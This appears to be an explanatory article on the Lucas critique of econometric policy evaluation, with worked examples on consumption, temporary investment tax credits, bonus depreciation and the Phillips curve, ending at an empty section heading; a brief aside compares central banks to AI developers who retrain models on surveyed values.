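# The Lucas critique and relationships that break when the measuring institution changes policy

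## What the Lucas critique claims

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics about using past data to predict the effects of a new policy. The American economist Robert Lucas set it out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had estimated how spending, investment, wages and prices moved together after the Second World War, and they used the estimates to advise governments on untried policies. Lucas objected that the estimates described behaviour under the old policies. People plan partly around what they expect the government to do, so a change in policy also changes the behaviour that the economists had measured.

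The argument matters most where one institution both measures a relationship and acts on it. The usual example is a central bank, which tracks inflation and unemployment and sets interest rates based on what it finds. AI developers who survey the public's values and retrain their models on the answers are in a somewhat similar position, though it is much less settled whether the argument applies to them.

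### Models with a fixed θ

In 1939 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen published the first model of the US economy, a system of equations that he had built at the League of Nations, as *Laws and Models at the League of Nations* recounts. By the 1960s economists were running much larger systems of this kind, with separate equations for household spending, business investment, and wages and prices. They used them to forecast the next few quarters, and also to simulate what the economy would do under policies that a government might adopt. Lucas wrote the framework behind the simulations as one equation:

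yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy in a given period, x holds the variables that come from outside the model (including policy), and ε is a random shock. F is the form of the equations, and θ is a list of numbers the economist has to learn from data, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. In the theory behind these models θ is fixed, so the economist can estimate it from the past, and every new year of data should sharpen the estimate. To judge a policy, the economist can feed in any future path of x, run the equations forward and compare the outcome with that of another path.

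Lucas's first piece of evidence was that forecasters did not work as if θ were fixed. They rarely checked their equations against the annual figures for 1929–1946, although years that extreme should be very informative if θ is constant. They often re-estimated important equations. If an equation's errors had the same sign for several quarters, they shifted its intercept by the average error, which made the Wharton model's actual forecasts better than forecasts from its published version.

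Lucas did not object to this practice as forecasting, and he thought the forecasts were good and likely to improve. But the practice fits a different model, proposed by the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which θ takes a small random step every period. A forecaster who keeps up with the latest value of θ will do well over a quarter or two. After n periods, though, the steps add n times the variance of a single step, so the added variance grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. A model can therefore forecast the next quarter accurately and still be useless for predicting the long-run effect of a policy, whatever causes θ to change.

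### Why θ depends on the policy rule

Lucas suspected that part of the movement had a cause. (Only part of it: he granted that new technology also shifts coefficients, so parameter drift, the change over time in a relationship's estimated coefficients, does not prove his case.) He dropped the idea of policy as an arbitrary path and put a policy rule in its place, meaning the systematic way in which an institution sets its instrument in response to conditions:

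xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

The parameters λ describe the rule, for example how sharply a central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up. The term η is a policy shock, a move that the rule does not explain. The parameters that describe private behaviour, previously θ, are now θ(λ), a function of the policy parameters. A new λ therefore affects the economy both by changing x and by changing how people respond to any given x.

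Lucas called his whole essay an elaboration of the syllogism behind θ(λ). An econometric model consists of people's decision rules, such as how much a household saves or when a firm buys machines. Those rules depend on what people expect, including what they expect of policy. A change of policy therefore changes the rules, which changes the model.

In a made-up example, much simpler than anything in Lucas's paper, a firm hires half a worker for every order it expects from the government next year. Under the government's rule, next year's orders equal 0.9 times this year's, plus some noise. With 100 orders this year, the firm expects 90 next year and hires 45 people. An economist who records orders and hiring finds 0.45 hires per order, year after year. If a surprise lifts this year's orders to 140, the economist correctly predicts 63 hires. Then the government announces that it will spread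 its contracts among more firms, so that from now on a firm's orders next year will be only 0.2 times this year's. With 100 orders, the firm now expects 20 and hires 10 people, but the economist's equation still predicts 45.

The figure of 0.45 is a reduced-form relationship, meaning a statistical link between observed variables that is estimated without modelling the decisions behind it. It is the product of the firm's 0.5 and the government's 0.9. Half a worker per *expected* order is a structural relationship, because it stays the same when the policy rule changes. Economists call such a number a deep parameter when it describes tastes or technology and they assume it does not depend on policy. In this example, θ(λ) = 0.5 × λ. An economist who knows this can calculate the new figure, 0.10, before the first year under the new rule ends.

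The example also shows why a model can forecast well for years and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy rule, which is what a government most wants to know. The surprise that brought 140 orders occurred under the existing rule. The firm still expected nine tenths of its orders to return, and there had been many similar surprises from which to estimate its response. The announcement changed the rule. It ended one policy regime, a period in which one policy rule is in force and people expect it to continue, and began another. More data from the old regime would not have improved the prediction of 45, because the equation already described that regime accurately. Lucas makes the same distinction in his tax example, between reviving a tax credit that firms know comes and goes and introducing one for the first time.

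The standard illustration is Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold. Nobody has ever robbed it, however much the government spent on guards in a given year. A statistician with only this record would find no link between guards and robberies and could recommend removing the guards. But the record comes entirely from a policy of heavy protection, under which would-be robbers stay away because they expect to fail. Adding or removing a few guards under that policy probably makes no difference. Removing them all would change what robbers expect, and predicting the result requires thinking about what robbers want and believe, which can't be learned from a record with no robberies.

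### How much depends on rational expectations

The economist had to know what the firm would expect under a rule it had never experienced to get from 0.45 to 0.10. Lucas handled this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's forecasts match the true probabilities of the world they live in, and these depend partly on the policy rule. The term comes from the economist John Muth.

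The destructive part of the critique needs a much weaker assumption than rational expectations. The old equation breaks if expectations respond to policy at all, even slowly or clumsily. For θ to stay fixed under any policy, people would have to keep the same view of the future even when the future itself changed character, which Lucas called the extreme assumption. Rational expectations matter in the constructive part, where the economist tries to predict the new θ. If the firm in the example needs three years to notice that its orders no longer come back, its hiring will fall gradually from 45 to 10, along a path that neither 0.45 nor 0.10 describes.

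Lucas claimed that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both have the same view of what policy will be. He did not assume that people can work out the government's true policy at once. If a government changes its rule through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn of the change gradually, perhaps seeing it at first only as more noise. Their responses may then follow no pattern that an economist could have predicted.

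The syllogism also has a gap about size, since it shows that θ changes when λ does but not by how much. Yet Lucas concluded that simulations with the existing models could, in principle, provide no useful information about the consequences of alternative policies. That much stronger claim holds only if the shifts are large in the cases that governments care about. He knew this, and most of the middle of the paper consists of worked examples on consumption, a tax credit for investment and the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. He also rejected the hope that θ changes slowly enough for a government to ignore it over the next few quarters. A tax surcharge announced as temporary can change household behaviour at once, and a slow shift has harmful effects that short-term advice tends to leave out.

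### Frisch, Haavelmo and the car throttle

Lucas made no great claim to originality. He wrote that nearly everything in his paper was at least implicit in Milton Friedman, in Muth and in Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He credited Knight with the original form of his view of prediction under a changed policy, and Muth with the modern one. He added that the founders of econometric policy analysis had anticipated most of his objections, citing a 1953 essay by Jacob Marschak and Tinbergen's discussion of what Tinbergen called qualitative policy. The fixed-θ framework that Lucas attacked also came from Tinbergen.

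Two Norwegians who do not appear in Lucas's references had come even closer. In 1938 the League of Nations held a conference in Cambridge on Tinbergen's statistical work, for which Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, published only in 1995. Frisch thought Tinbergen's work was perhaps the most important single advance in business cycle analysis for years, but he did not think it tested any theory of the business cycle. Tinbergen had more or less assumed that the relations he got by fitting curves to data were the same in kind as the relations of economic theory. Frisch thought this link was a delicate matter that nobody had properly examined.

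*Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, 2011) describes Frisch's geometrical reason for his doubts. Suppose three variables obey two relations at once. Each relation is a plane in three-dimensional space, and every observation has to lie in both, so apart from random errors the data fall along the line where the planes cross. Infinitely many planes pass through that line, so an economist can fit one closely without finding either of the relations that produced the data.

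Trygve Haavelmo, Frisch's student and assistant, turned this into a general account of why economic relationships break in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He gave the example of a car. If you drive it on a flat, dry road and record its speed at different positions of the gas pedal, you will get an accurate relationship, good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But this relationship doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more, because they describe some parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. He defined autonomy more exactly by imagining the class of all structures an economy might have. A relation has greater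 autonomy if it holds in a larger part of that class.

The same chapter distinguishes between a factor's *potential* and *factual* influence. Potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed and everything else stayed the same. Factual influence is how much of the variation in a given set of data comes from that factor. At Fort Knox, guards have a large potential influence on robberies but no factual influence in the recorded data.

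Haavelmo also used algebra to show what a change of policy does. A system of equations, each describing one part of the economy, can be solved so that each unknown is a function of factors outside the system. The solved equations describe the existing data as well as the originals do. If one original equation is replaced, the other originals still hold, but the whole solved system generally changes because the solved equations combine the originals. This is an early form of the distinction between structural and reduced-form relationships. A speaker in the discussions printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* later said that what carries over from the past to a new economic regime may be a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given x.

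The case nearest to Lucas's concerns banks. In Haavelmo's simplified economy prices rise when the banks lend more than savers deposit. The banks, to protect their liquidity, raise their interest rate whenever that happens and lower it in the opposite case. With k for the response of prices and c for the response of the banks:

change in prices = k × (lending − saving)

change in interest rate = c × (lending − saving)

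and therefore: change in prices = (k/c) × change in interest rate

While the banks keep to their rule, prices and interest rates rise and fall together. In the underlying model, a rate held above its normal level *lowers* prices, but an observer could easily conclude the opposite from this pattern, that a bank which wants lower prices should cut its rate. The slope k/c also depends on c, a parameter of the banks' own policy. If the banks began to react twice as strongly, the slope would halve, with no change in any saver or firm. Haavelmo concluded that the relationship was of no use for judging a change in interest policy.

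This anticipates most of Lucas's point by thirty-two years. Haavelmo's savers and firms behave the same way throughout, and the observed relationship breaks only because it also depended on the banks' behaviour. Lucas added that the savers and firms will change their behaviour too. Haavelmo used the current rise in prices to represent people's expectations of later prices, with fixed coefficients. Lucas's argument casts doubt on even those coefficients, since under a different bank policy a rise in prices today may be a poor guide to prices tomorrow.

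That raises the question of how far to search for more basic relationships. Economists who accepted the critique generally stopped at tastes and technology. The economist David Glasner, in *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), objects that in an interdependent economy the behaviour of single households and firms also depends on the state of the whole, so no set of relationships is more basic than the rest. Lars Pålsson Syll, in an essay that a reader posted under Glasner's article, quotes Lucas's later remark that it seems "reasonable to hope" that tastes and technology do not vary systematically with policy, and calls this a weak justification for so large an assumption. Both objections seem fair against imitative versions of the remedy, which treat any model with optimising households as safe. They do not weaken the critique's diagnosis, because if even the deep parameters change with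 policy, the old reduced-form equations are even less reliable. Haavelmo had already allowed that autonomy is a matter of degree, that any system of relations might follow from a more basic one, and that no formal method identifies the relations that will last, so he called finding them an art.

Lucas addressed his advice to governments as well as modellers, and he favoured announced rules over case-by-case discretion. He wrote that an official with a free hand might well do better than any rule, but that nobody could establish this from data, because rules are the only policies whose consequences economists can compare scientifically. Economists have some hope of estimating θ(λ) when people have discussed and understood a rule, but none when decisions are unannounced. Lucas therefore concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take the public into their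 confidence, which he thought was consistent with a preference for democratic decision making.

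## The temporary tax credit in Lucas's own example

To show how wrong the old equations could be, Lucas needed cases where economists understood people's decisions well enough to work out the right prediction and compare it with what the old equations predicted. He began with household spending, which he thought was the easiest to discuss with confidence because the theory was sound and fit the data unusually well.

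### Spending out of permanent income

Lucas's example uses Milton Friedman's theory that households spend a share k of their permanent income, which is the steady yearly income worth as much as the uneven income they expect. A lasting rise in income raises permanent income by the full amount, while a windfall barely changes it. Households often can't tell at first which they have received, so they judge from past income.

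Muth worked out the best way to do this when some changes in income last and others are gone after a year. The best forecast for every future year is then the same weighted average of past incomes, in which each year counts w times as much as the year after it. If most changes in income are temporary, w is high and households react slowly to a good year. Putting this forecast into Friedman's theory gives the equation that an economist would find in the data:

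spending = k × [(1 − β) × this year's income + β × (1 − w) × (this year's income + w × last year's + w² × the year before's + …)]

Here β is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next year.

Suppose k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and w = 0.6 (illustrative values, not Lucas's). The government announces that it will pay a household an extra 100 a year permanently, and the household believes it. Permanent income rises by 100, so spending rises by 90 at once. The old equation treats the first payment like any rise in income under the old regime, when households expected only 40 per cent of such a rise to last, so it predicts that spending will rise by 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4) × 100, or about 39. It predicts 59 for the second year and 72 for the third, and comes within 7 of the actual 90 in the fifth.

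Lucas showed that this kind of error can be permanent. In his next case the supplement grows every year. With the values above and growth of 3 per cent, the old equation's prediction settles at about 41 per cent of the true effect. He also considered a policy of random supplements that average zero. Households that know about the policy give less weight to the latest year's income, because more of its movement is now noise. The old equation still predicts average spending correctly, but its predictions of the size of the fluctuations are permanently wrong. If w rose from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, an extra 100 in one year would raise that year's spending by about 22 instead of 39.

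Lucas called such forecasts "correctibly incorrect". An economist who knows Friedman's theory and knows that the supplement is permanent can calculate the 90. Nobody can do that calculation when a government surprises or fools people, but the old equation is no more reliable in that case.

### A credit that firms expect to end

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Hall and Jorgenson (1967), in *Tax policy and investment behavior*, estimated how such tax changes affect investment, and Lucas considered their work the state of the art at its best. They combined interest, depreciation and taxes into the implicit rental price, which is what it costs a firm to use a machine for a year. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* sets out a version in which the amount of capital firms want rises with output and falls with the rental price.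 A year's investment is the change in that amount plus the replacement of worn-out capital. To judge a tax policy, the economist recalculates the rental price under the new tax and runs the model again.

Lucas objected that this calculation treats every tax change as permanent. He thought this was a technicality for many questions in public finance, but not for a credit meant to fight recessions. Its purpose is to make firms reschedule their investment, which they will do only if they think the credit is temporary.

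To see why, take a machine that costs 100, a credit of 10 per cent, a cost of capital r of 14 per cent a year and depreciation d of 15 per cent. (The two rates are the ones Lucas took from Hall and Jorgenson. The tax on profits does not affect the comparison, so it can be left out.) The firm pays for the machine and bears the cost of capital for a year. It then still has 85 per cent of a machine, which is worth whatever the same amount of new machine would cost at that point. The cost of a year's use therefore depends on next year's credit as well as this year's:

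| Credit this year | Credit that firms expect next year | Cost of using the machine for a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 114 − 85 = 29 |
| 10 | 10 | 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1 |
| 10 | none | 102.6 − 85 = 17.6 |
| none | 10 | 114 − 76.5 = 37.5 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by 2.9, which is 10 per cent of 29. A credit about to end lowers it by 11.4, because the firm buys at a discount and a year later owns a machine that other firms can only buy at full price. So a firm that planned to buy a machine next year has a strong reason to buy it now. The last row shows the opposite effect, where firms that expect a credit next year wait rather than pay full price today.

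Lucas combined these effects by imagining a credit that comes and goes at random. Let q be the chance that an absent credit is introduced next year, and p the chance that a credit in force continues. Relative to the effect of a permanent credit, switching this one on has an effect on investment of

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)] / (r + d)

With q = 0 and p = 1, the credit is permanent, as Hall and Jorgenson assumed, and the ratio is 1. With q = 1 and p = 0, the credit is on every other year, and the ratio is 1.99/0.29, or about 7. The table shows the same ratio, with the cost falling by 19.9 (from 37.5 to 17.6) instead of 2.9. For a more realistic estimate, Lucas took a credit that is off for five years on average and on for one. Then q = 1/5 and p = 0, and the ratio is 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5.

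Both figures apply to the return of a credit that firms know comes and goes. The first credit ever offered would have a smaller effect, because firms would not yet be delaying purchases in the hope of one. In that case the cost falls from 29 to 17.6, and the ratio is about 3.9.

Lucas also assumed, "purely for convenience", that firms adjust fully to the new conditions within one year. He admitted in his notes that the ratio depends on this assumption and would probably be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays, but it may be much smaller. If one period in the formula lasts two years, with both rates compounded, the 7 becomes 3.5, and with a period of four years it becomes 1.9. (This is a rough guide, because lengthening the period also lengthens the credit.) GAO's *Investment Tax Credit*, a 1978 review of earlier studies by the US Congress's audit office, concluded that investment took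 about two to four years to respond significantly to a change in the credit. Lucas concluded that the stimulus "may well be several times greater" than Hall and Jorgenson's estimates implied. His calculation is strong evidence that the old method could be badly wrong, but the size of the multiple depends heavily on how fast firms can act.

*The Investment Tax Credit*, a later evaluation that used a macroeconometric model, found much less stimulus per dollar of lost revenue than economists had assumed, partly because the favoured investment crowded out other investment. It also found that changes in the credit had tended to destabilise the economy. These findings do not refute Lucas's calculation, which covers a single industry and holds the price of machines and the cost of capital fixed, but they do mean that a large ratio for one industry cannot simply be applied to the whole economy.

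### What firms did with bonus depreciation

The best later evidence comes from a different tax break. US firms normally deduct the price of equipment from their taxable income in instalments over several years. In 2002 Congress allowed them to deduct 30 per cent at once, and in 2003 it raised the share to 50 per cent. This "bonus depreciation" lets a firm deduct the same total sooner. Both laws covered only equipment in place by the end of 2004, apart from some large projects.

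Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, give the example of a firm that spends $1 million on computers. With 50 per cent bonus depreciation, its tax saving in the first year rises from $70,000 to $210,000. Its later savings shrink, so the gain in present value is only about $20,000, or 2 per cent of the price. The gain is larger for power lines and farm buildings, which firms normally write off over 15 or 20 years. Offices and warehouses, which firms write off over 39 years, did not qualify.

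House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, fitted forecasting equations for 36 types of capital to data from 1965 to 2000 and projected investment in each type through 2006. Using the old equations is consistent with the Lucas critique, because the projections only had to estimate what would have happened without the new policy. Investment exceeded the projections by more in the types that gained most from the bonus. House and Shapiro estimated that when a temporary subsidy cuts the cost of long-lived equipment by 1 per cent, investment in it rises by between 6 and 14 per cent.

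House and Shapiro cite Lucas's reasoning and take it a step further. A power line is useful for decades, so its value hardly depends on whether a tax break is in force this year. A firm that will need one soon can gain almost the whole subsidy by buying it early. The ratio in Lucas's formula likewise grows without limit as r and d approach zero. In House and Shapiro's model, the rush ends only when the extra cost of producing and installing so much equipment at once offsets the subsidy.

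That rising cost, which Lucas left out, makes the advantage of a temporary subsidy over a permanent one much smaller. In one of House and Shapiro's worked cases, capital depreciates by 10 per cent a year and each 1 per cent rise in the cost of investing goes with 10 per cent more investment. A 1 per cent subsidy then raises investment by about 8.4 per cent if it lasts one year and by about 3.8 per cent if it is permanent. The temporary subsidy's effect is still more than twice as large, but not four or seven times as large.

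The timing offers some direct evidence that firms looked ahead. Investment in the favoured types had already risen in the last quarter of 2001, although President Bush did not sign the law until March 2002. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in October with the same provision, backdated to 11 September, and press reports described it as sure to become law. An equation in which firms respond only to taxes already in force would have missed this early rise. But investment did not clearly return to normal in 2005, after the policy ended, perhaps because some large projects still qualified and because Congress had extended a similar break for small businesses.

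Zwick and Mahon studied this episode and a second one that began in 2008, using the tax returns of more than 120,000 firms. They compared industries that mostly buy long-lived equipment with industries that mostly buy short-lived equipment, before and during each episode. This comparison removes the effects of a recession as long as the recession hits both groups equally. They estimated that the bonus raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4 per cent in 2001–2004 and by 16.9 per cent in 2008–2010. Spending on structures, which mostly did not qualify, showed no clear response, so a general boom in the favoured industries is an unlikely explanation for the increases.

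Some of Zwick and Mahon's other results fit less well with Lucas's assumption that firms plan ahead. A loss-making firm owes no tax this year, but it can carry the deduction forward and save tax later. A firm that planned ahead would count those later savings, even if it discounted them somewhat, yet Zwick and Mahon could detect no response among loss-making firms. They found the same pattern with a separate rule that lets smaller firms deduct all their equipment spending up to a fixed limit. Many profitable firms spent within a few hundred dollars of the limit, and their spending moved with it when Congress raised it. Loss-making firms did not cluster at the limit.

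Firms therefore seem to care a great deal about cash in hand. Zwick and Mahon suggest that many have trouble borrowing, or that they make occasional large investments that a tax break can trigger. Either would make firms respond strongly to a permanent bonus as well as a temporary one, so a large response does not show that firms were hurrying to beat a deadline. Hurrying might have caused a slump in investment afterwards, and Zwick and Mahon found none that they could distinguish from zero. This is only weak evidence against Lucas, because House and Shapiro's theory also predicts no sharp slump. When firms buy long-lived equipment early, the resulting drop in purchases is spread over many later years.

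Neither study compares temporary and permanent versions of the same tax break, as a direct test of Lucas's ratio would require. On one standard measure, Zwick and Mahon's estimated response is more than twice the average in earlier studies of other tax reforms. They attribute the difference to better data, to the many small firms in their sample, and perhaps to the bonus being aimed directly at investment. The largest firms in their data responded about as much as firms in the earlier studies. The evidence therefore supports Lucas's claim that expectations of tax policy affect investment, but it does not establish a multiple near 4.5.

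### Guessing what Congress will do

Lucas could put values for p and q into his formula because he had invented the policy. He wrote that an economist assessing the real credit of 1962 would have to infer the rule that produced it, or the rule that firms thought had produced it. This would be difficult, perhaps impossible, because the policy was new.

Bonus depreciation raised the same problem forty years later. House and Shapiro report a January 2004 survey in which 62 per cent of business economists expected Congress to extend the bonus. Congress let it lapse at the end of the year, brought it back in 2008 and later raised it to 100 per cent. If a firm facing Lucas's credit put the chance of renewal at 62 per cent (p = 0.62 and q = 0), his formula would give a ratio of about 2.1. If the firm were certain that the credit would end, the ratio would be about 3.9. A change in the firm's expectations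 about Congress would therefore nearly double the effect of the same law.

Lucas also preferred rules to ad hoc measures in taxation, and he expected good estimates only for rules built into the tax system in a stable and well-understood way. He noted that a credit meant to steady the economy would have to respond to signs of future demand, so p and q would vary with those signs. If the law named the indicator and the level at which the credit begins, firms and economists could both estimate the odds of a credit from the indicator's past behaviour. Firms would still have to pay attention to the law, and House and Shapiro cite tax-return evidence that many businesses, especially small ones, did not claim the full bonus on qualifying purchases.

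## Unemployment and inflation in the 1970s

The third example in Lucas's 1976 paper was the relationship between unemployment and inflation. Governments cared more about this relationship than about the investment tax credit, and it broke down around the time Lucas was writing, so economists could compare his argument with events. They agree that the old relationship failed but still disagree about how much of the failure he explained.

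### From a British curve to a policy menu

The Phillips curve takes its name from A. W. Phillips, an economist born in New Zealand. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation Between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, treated labour like any other commodity, whose price rises when demand for it is high relative to supply. When few people are out of work, firms have to raise wages faster to attract the workers they need. He condensed the British figures for 1861–1913 into six averages and fitted a curve to them by trial and error. The encyclopedia article *Phillips Curve* reproduces his equation, which amounts to

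wage growth = 9.638 / U^1.394 − 0.9

where U is the unemployment rate in per cent. At 2 per cent unemployment, wages grow by about 2.8 per cent a year. At 5.5 per cent unemployment they do not grow at all. The figures for 1948–57 also lay close to the curve, as Humphrey (1986) notes, which made it look stable over nearly a century.

Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, related unemployment to prices instead of wages. This conversion assumes that firms set prices at a fixed markup over their wage costs. They described the result as a "menu of choice" between degrees of unemployment and price stability. On this reading, a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation.

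Historians doubt that Samuelson and Solow recommended this. Schwarzer (2013), in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the "Menu of Choice"*, finds that they offered a trade-off, but with a great deal of scepticism. Forder, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, finds that readers in the 1960s did not take their paper as a case for inflation.

The large forecasting models contained a permanent trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Lucas traced it to a 1955 version of a US model by Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger, and complained that every forecasting model since had kept it with little change. He and the economist Thomas Sargent later wrote in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1979) that the models of the late 1960s implied the United States could keep unemployment at 4 per cent if it accepted inflation of 4 per cent a year.

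### Why Friedman and Phelps expected the curve to shift

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman rejected the permanent trade-off in papers of 1967 and 1968. Workers and firms, they argued, care about what a wage will buy. If both sides expect prices to rise by 4 per cent, a 4 per cent pay rise leaves the worker no better off and the firm's labour no dearer. The Phillips curve therefore holds only for a given expected rate of inflation, and it moves up when people come to expect more:

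inflation = expected inflation + a × (natural rate − unemployment)

The coefficient *a* measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation matches what people expected.

Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent, a is 1, and people start by expecting stable prices. The government spends enough to hold unemployment at 4 per cent. Inflation is 1 per cent in the first year, as the old curve predicts. If people then expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's, inflation is 2 per cent in the second year, 3 per cent in the third and 10 per cent in the tenth. Low unemployment today leaves the government with worse options later, so Phelps treated the choice as one between the present and the future.

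US inflation soon rose far above anything in the post-war data. Prices had risen by an average of only 1.9 per cent a year between 1952 and 1967. Inflation peaked at 12 per cent in December 1974 and again at more than 14 per cent in March 1980, according to Federal Reserve data reported in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015). Unemployment reached 9 per cent in 1975. Economists called the combination of high inflation and high unemployment stagflation. Lucas and Sargent pointed out that unemployment in the 1970s was the highest of any decade since the 1930s, although according to the models so much monetary and fiscal stimulus should have produced the lowest since the 1940s. They called this "econometric failure on a grand scale".

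Friedman and Phelps had predicted that higher inflation would no longer reduce unemployment. Their equation less easily explains why both rose together after the autumn of 1973. When unemployment is above the natural rate, inflation should be lower than people expected, but it jumped to 12 per cent, which was surely not lower than most people expected. Most of the later dispute between Lucas and his opponents concerned this joint rise.

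### Sellers who see only their own price

Friedman and Phelps gave a reason for the curve to shift, but Lucas wanted to derive the curve itself from the decisions of people who make the best use of what they know. He imagined suppliers selling the same good in many separate markets. Each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the average price in the others, so it cannot be sure whether an unusually high price reflects strong local demand or a rise in all prices. Producing more is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, because everything the supplier buys costs more too.

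The supplier can't tell which has happened, but it knows from experience how much prices usually vary for each reason. Let v be the variance of relative prices, meaning the differences between markets, and u the variance of the general price level around what people expected. (Prices and output are in logarithms, so small differences are close to percentages.) The best guess is then a weighted average:

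guess of the general price level = (1 − s) × own price + s × expected price level

s = v / (v + u)

Subtracting this guess from the supplier's own price leaves s × (own price − expected price level), which is how much the supplier thinks its relative price has risen. It changes its output by b times that amount. Local differences cancel out over many markets, so for the whole economy

output = normal output + b × s × (price level − expected price level)

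With v = 1 and u = 1, s is 0.5, so a supplier that finds its price 2 per cent above the expected level attributes half of the rise, 1 per cent, to a gain in its relative price. If b is 2, it produces 2 per cent more. If the general price level becomes much more erratic, so that u rises from 1 to 9, s falls to 0.1. The supplier then attributes only 0.2 per cent of the same 2 per cent rise to a relative gain and produces 0.4 per cent more, even though its tastes and technology have not changed.

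Lucas expected b to be fairly stable, because it depends on how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for v to vary systematically with policy. But u increases when policy makes total spending more erratic, so the measured slope, b × s, depends partly on the policy rule.

Higher average inflation separately affects output by changing what suppliers expect. Take b = 2 and s = 0.5 again, so the slope is 1, and suppose inflation averages 2 per cent a year, with unpredictable variation. Suppliers know this and expect 2 per cent every year. Output is 1 per cent above normal when inflation is 3 per cent, and 1 per cent below normal when inflation is 1 per cent. An economist who plots many such years finds a stable line, and adding past inflation to the equation does not improve the fit. The line seems to imply that the government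 could hold output 3 per cent above normal by holding inflation at 5 per cent.

Suppose that the government does this and suppliers know it. They expect 5 per cent inflation, so 5 per cent brings only normal output. A year of 3 per cent inflation, which used to bring a small boom, now brings output 2 per cent below normal. The slope is still 1, but the line has moved. Steady inflation, whatever its rate, produces no extra output, because the extra output in the old data came only from inflation that suppliers had not expected.

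Economists thought they could test Friedman and Phelps's claim by including past inflation in their equations, to capture slow adjustment, and adding up the coefficients to find the long-run effect of a lasting rise in inflation. If Friedman and Phelps were right, the sum should be zero. According to Lucas, most of the major models had been tested this way, and the results had uniformly contradicted Friedman and Phelps.

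Lucas showed that the test could find a lasting trade-off between inflation and output even if none existed. Suppose 60 per cent of any year's inflation carries over into the next. Suppliers know this, so they forecast inflation as a constant plus 0.6 times last year's rate, and output rises by 1 per cent for each percentage point of inflation above their forecast. The estimated equation then has a coefficient of 1 on this year's inflation and −0.6 on last year's. An economist who adds the two concludes that each extra point of permanent inflation raises output permanently by 0.4 per cent. But the 0.6 describes how inflation behaved under the old policy. A permanent rise in inflation requires a different policy, and suppliers who understand that policy will forecast differently.

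The model's account of recessions is less convincing than its account of expectations. Governments publish price indices every month, so suppliers should soon find out whether all prices have risen, yet booms and slumps last for years. Lucas dealt with this in an earlier version of the model by letting output depend partly on last year's output. He acknowledged there that his work with Leonard Rapping could not fully explain the persistence of employment through mistaken price expectations. This weakens his theory of the business cycle much more than it weakens the critique, because the line will move whenever unexpected inflation raises output and expected inflation does not, whatever the reason for the difference.

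### Eighteen countries between 1951 and 1967

The earlier version appeared in Lucas's *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), which tested the idea using annual data from eighteen countries, all those for which his United Nations source had unbroken series. Lucas could not directly test whether average inflation affects average output, because he had to measure normal output by fitting a trend, and deviations from a fitted trend average zero whether or not inflation has an effect. He instead tested the prediction about the slope of the output-inflation tradeoff.

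For each country Lucas estimated how much of an increase in total money spending went into real output in the same year, with the rest going into prices. In the model this share depends on s, so it should be large where spending is steady and small where spending is erratic. Sixteen of the countries had fairly steady spending, and their estimated shares ranged from 0.287 to 0.910. The other two, Argentina and Paraguay, had shares close to zero:

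| Country | Average inflation (%) | Standard deviation of inflation (points) | Standard deviation of output around trend (%) | Share of extra spending going into output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.910 |
| Argentina | 22.0 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 0.011 |
| Paraguay | 15.7 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 0.022 |

In the United States, an extra 1 per cent of spending raised output by about 0.9 per cent in the same year. In Argentina it produced no detectable increase in output, and prices rose roughly one for one with spending.

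A simpler argument uses only the standard deviations, not the model. Argentine inflation varied about seventeen times as much as American inflation, yet output varied by the same amount in both countries. If every country had the same stable trade-off, larger swings in inflation would go with larger swings in output. Lucas concluded that the trade-off "tends to fade away the more frequently it is used, or abused".

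Lucas acknowledged that his sample really provided only two "points", a group of calm countries and a pair of volatile ones, and that for many countries the equations fitted much worse than economists expected of annual data. For several, they explained almost none of the movement in inflation. His prediction hardly shows up within the calm group, where his published figures for the sixteen countries give a correlation of only about −0.2 between the variance of spending growth and the estimated share. Canada had the most erratic spending of the sixteen and Britain the steadiest, but Canada's share was higher than Britain's.

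Argentina and Paraguay had high average inflation as well as erratic inflation, and the test cannot separate their effects. Firms facing high inflation may change their prices more often or link their contracts to a price index. Extra spending would then quickly raise prices even if everyone knew the general price level exactly. This explanation competes with Lucas's model but supports his critique equally well, because how often firms change their prices would also depend on the policy regime. The data are therefore good evidence that the American slope would not have held under a policy like Argentina's, but much weaker evidence about what a modest rise in American inflation would do, or how soon.

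### Oil, food and past inflation

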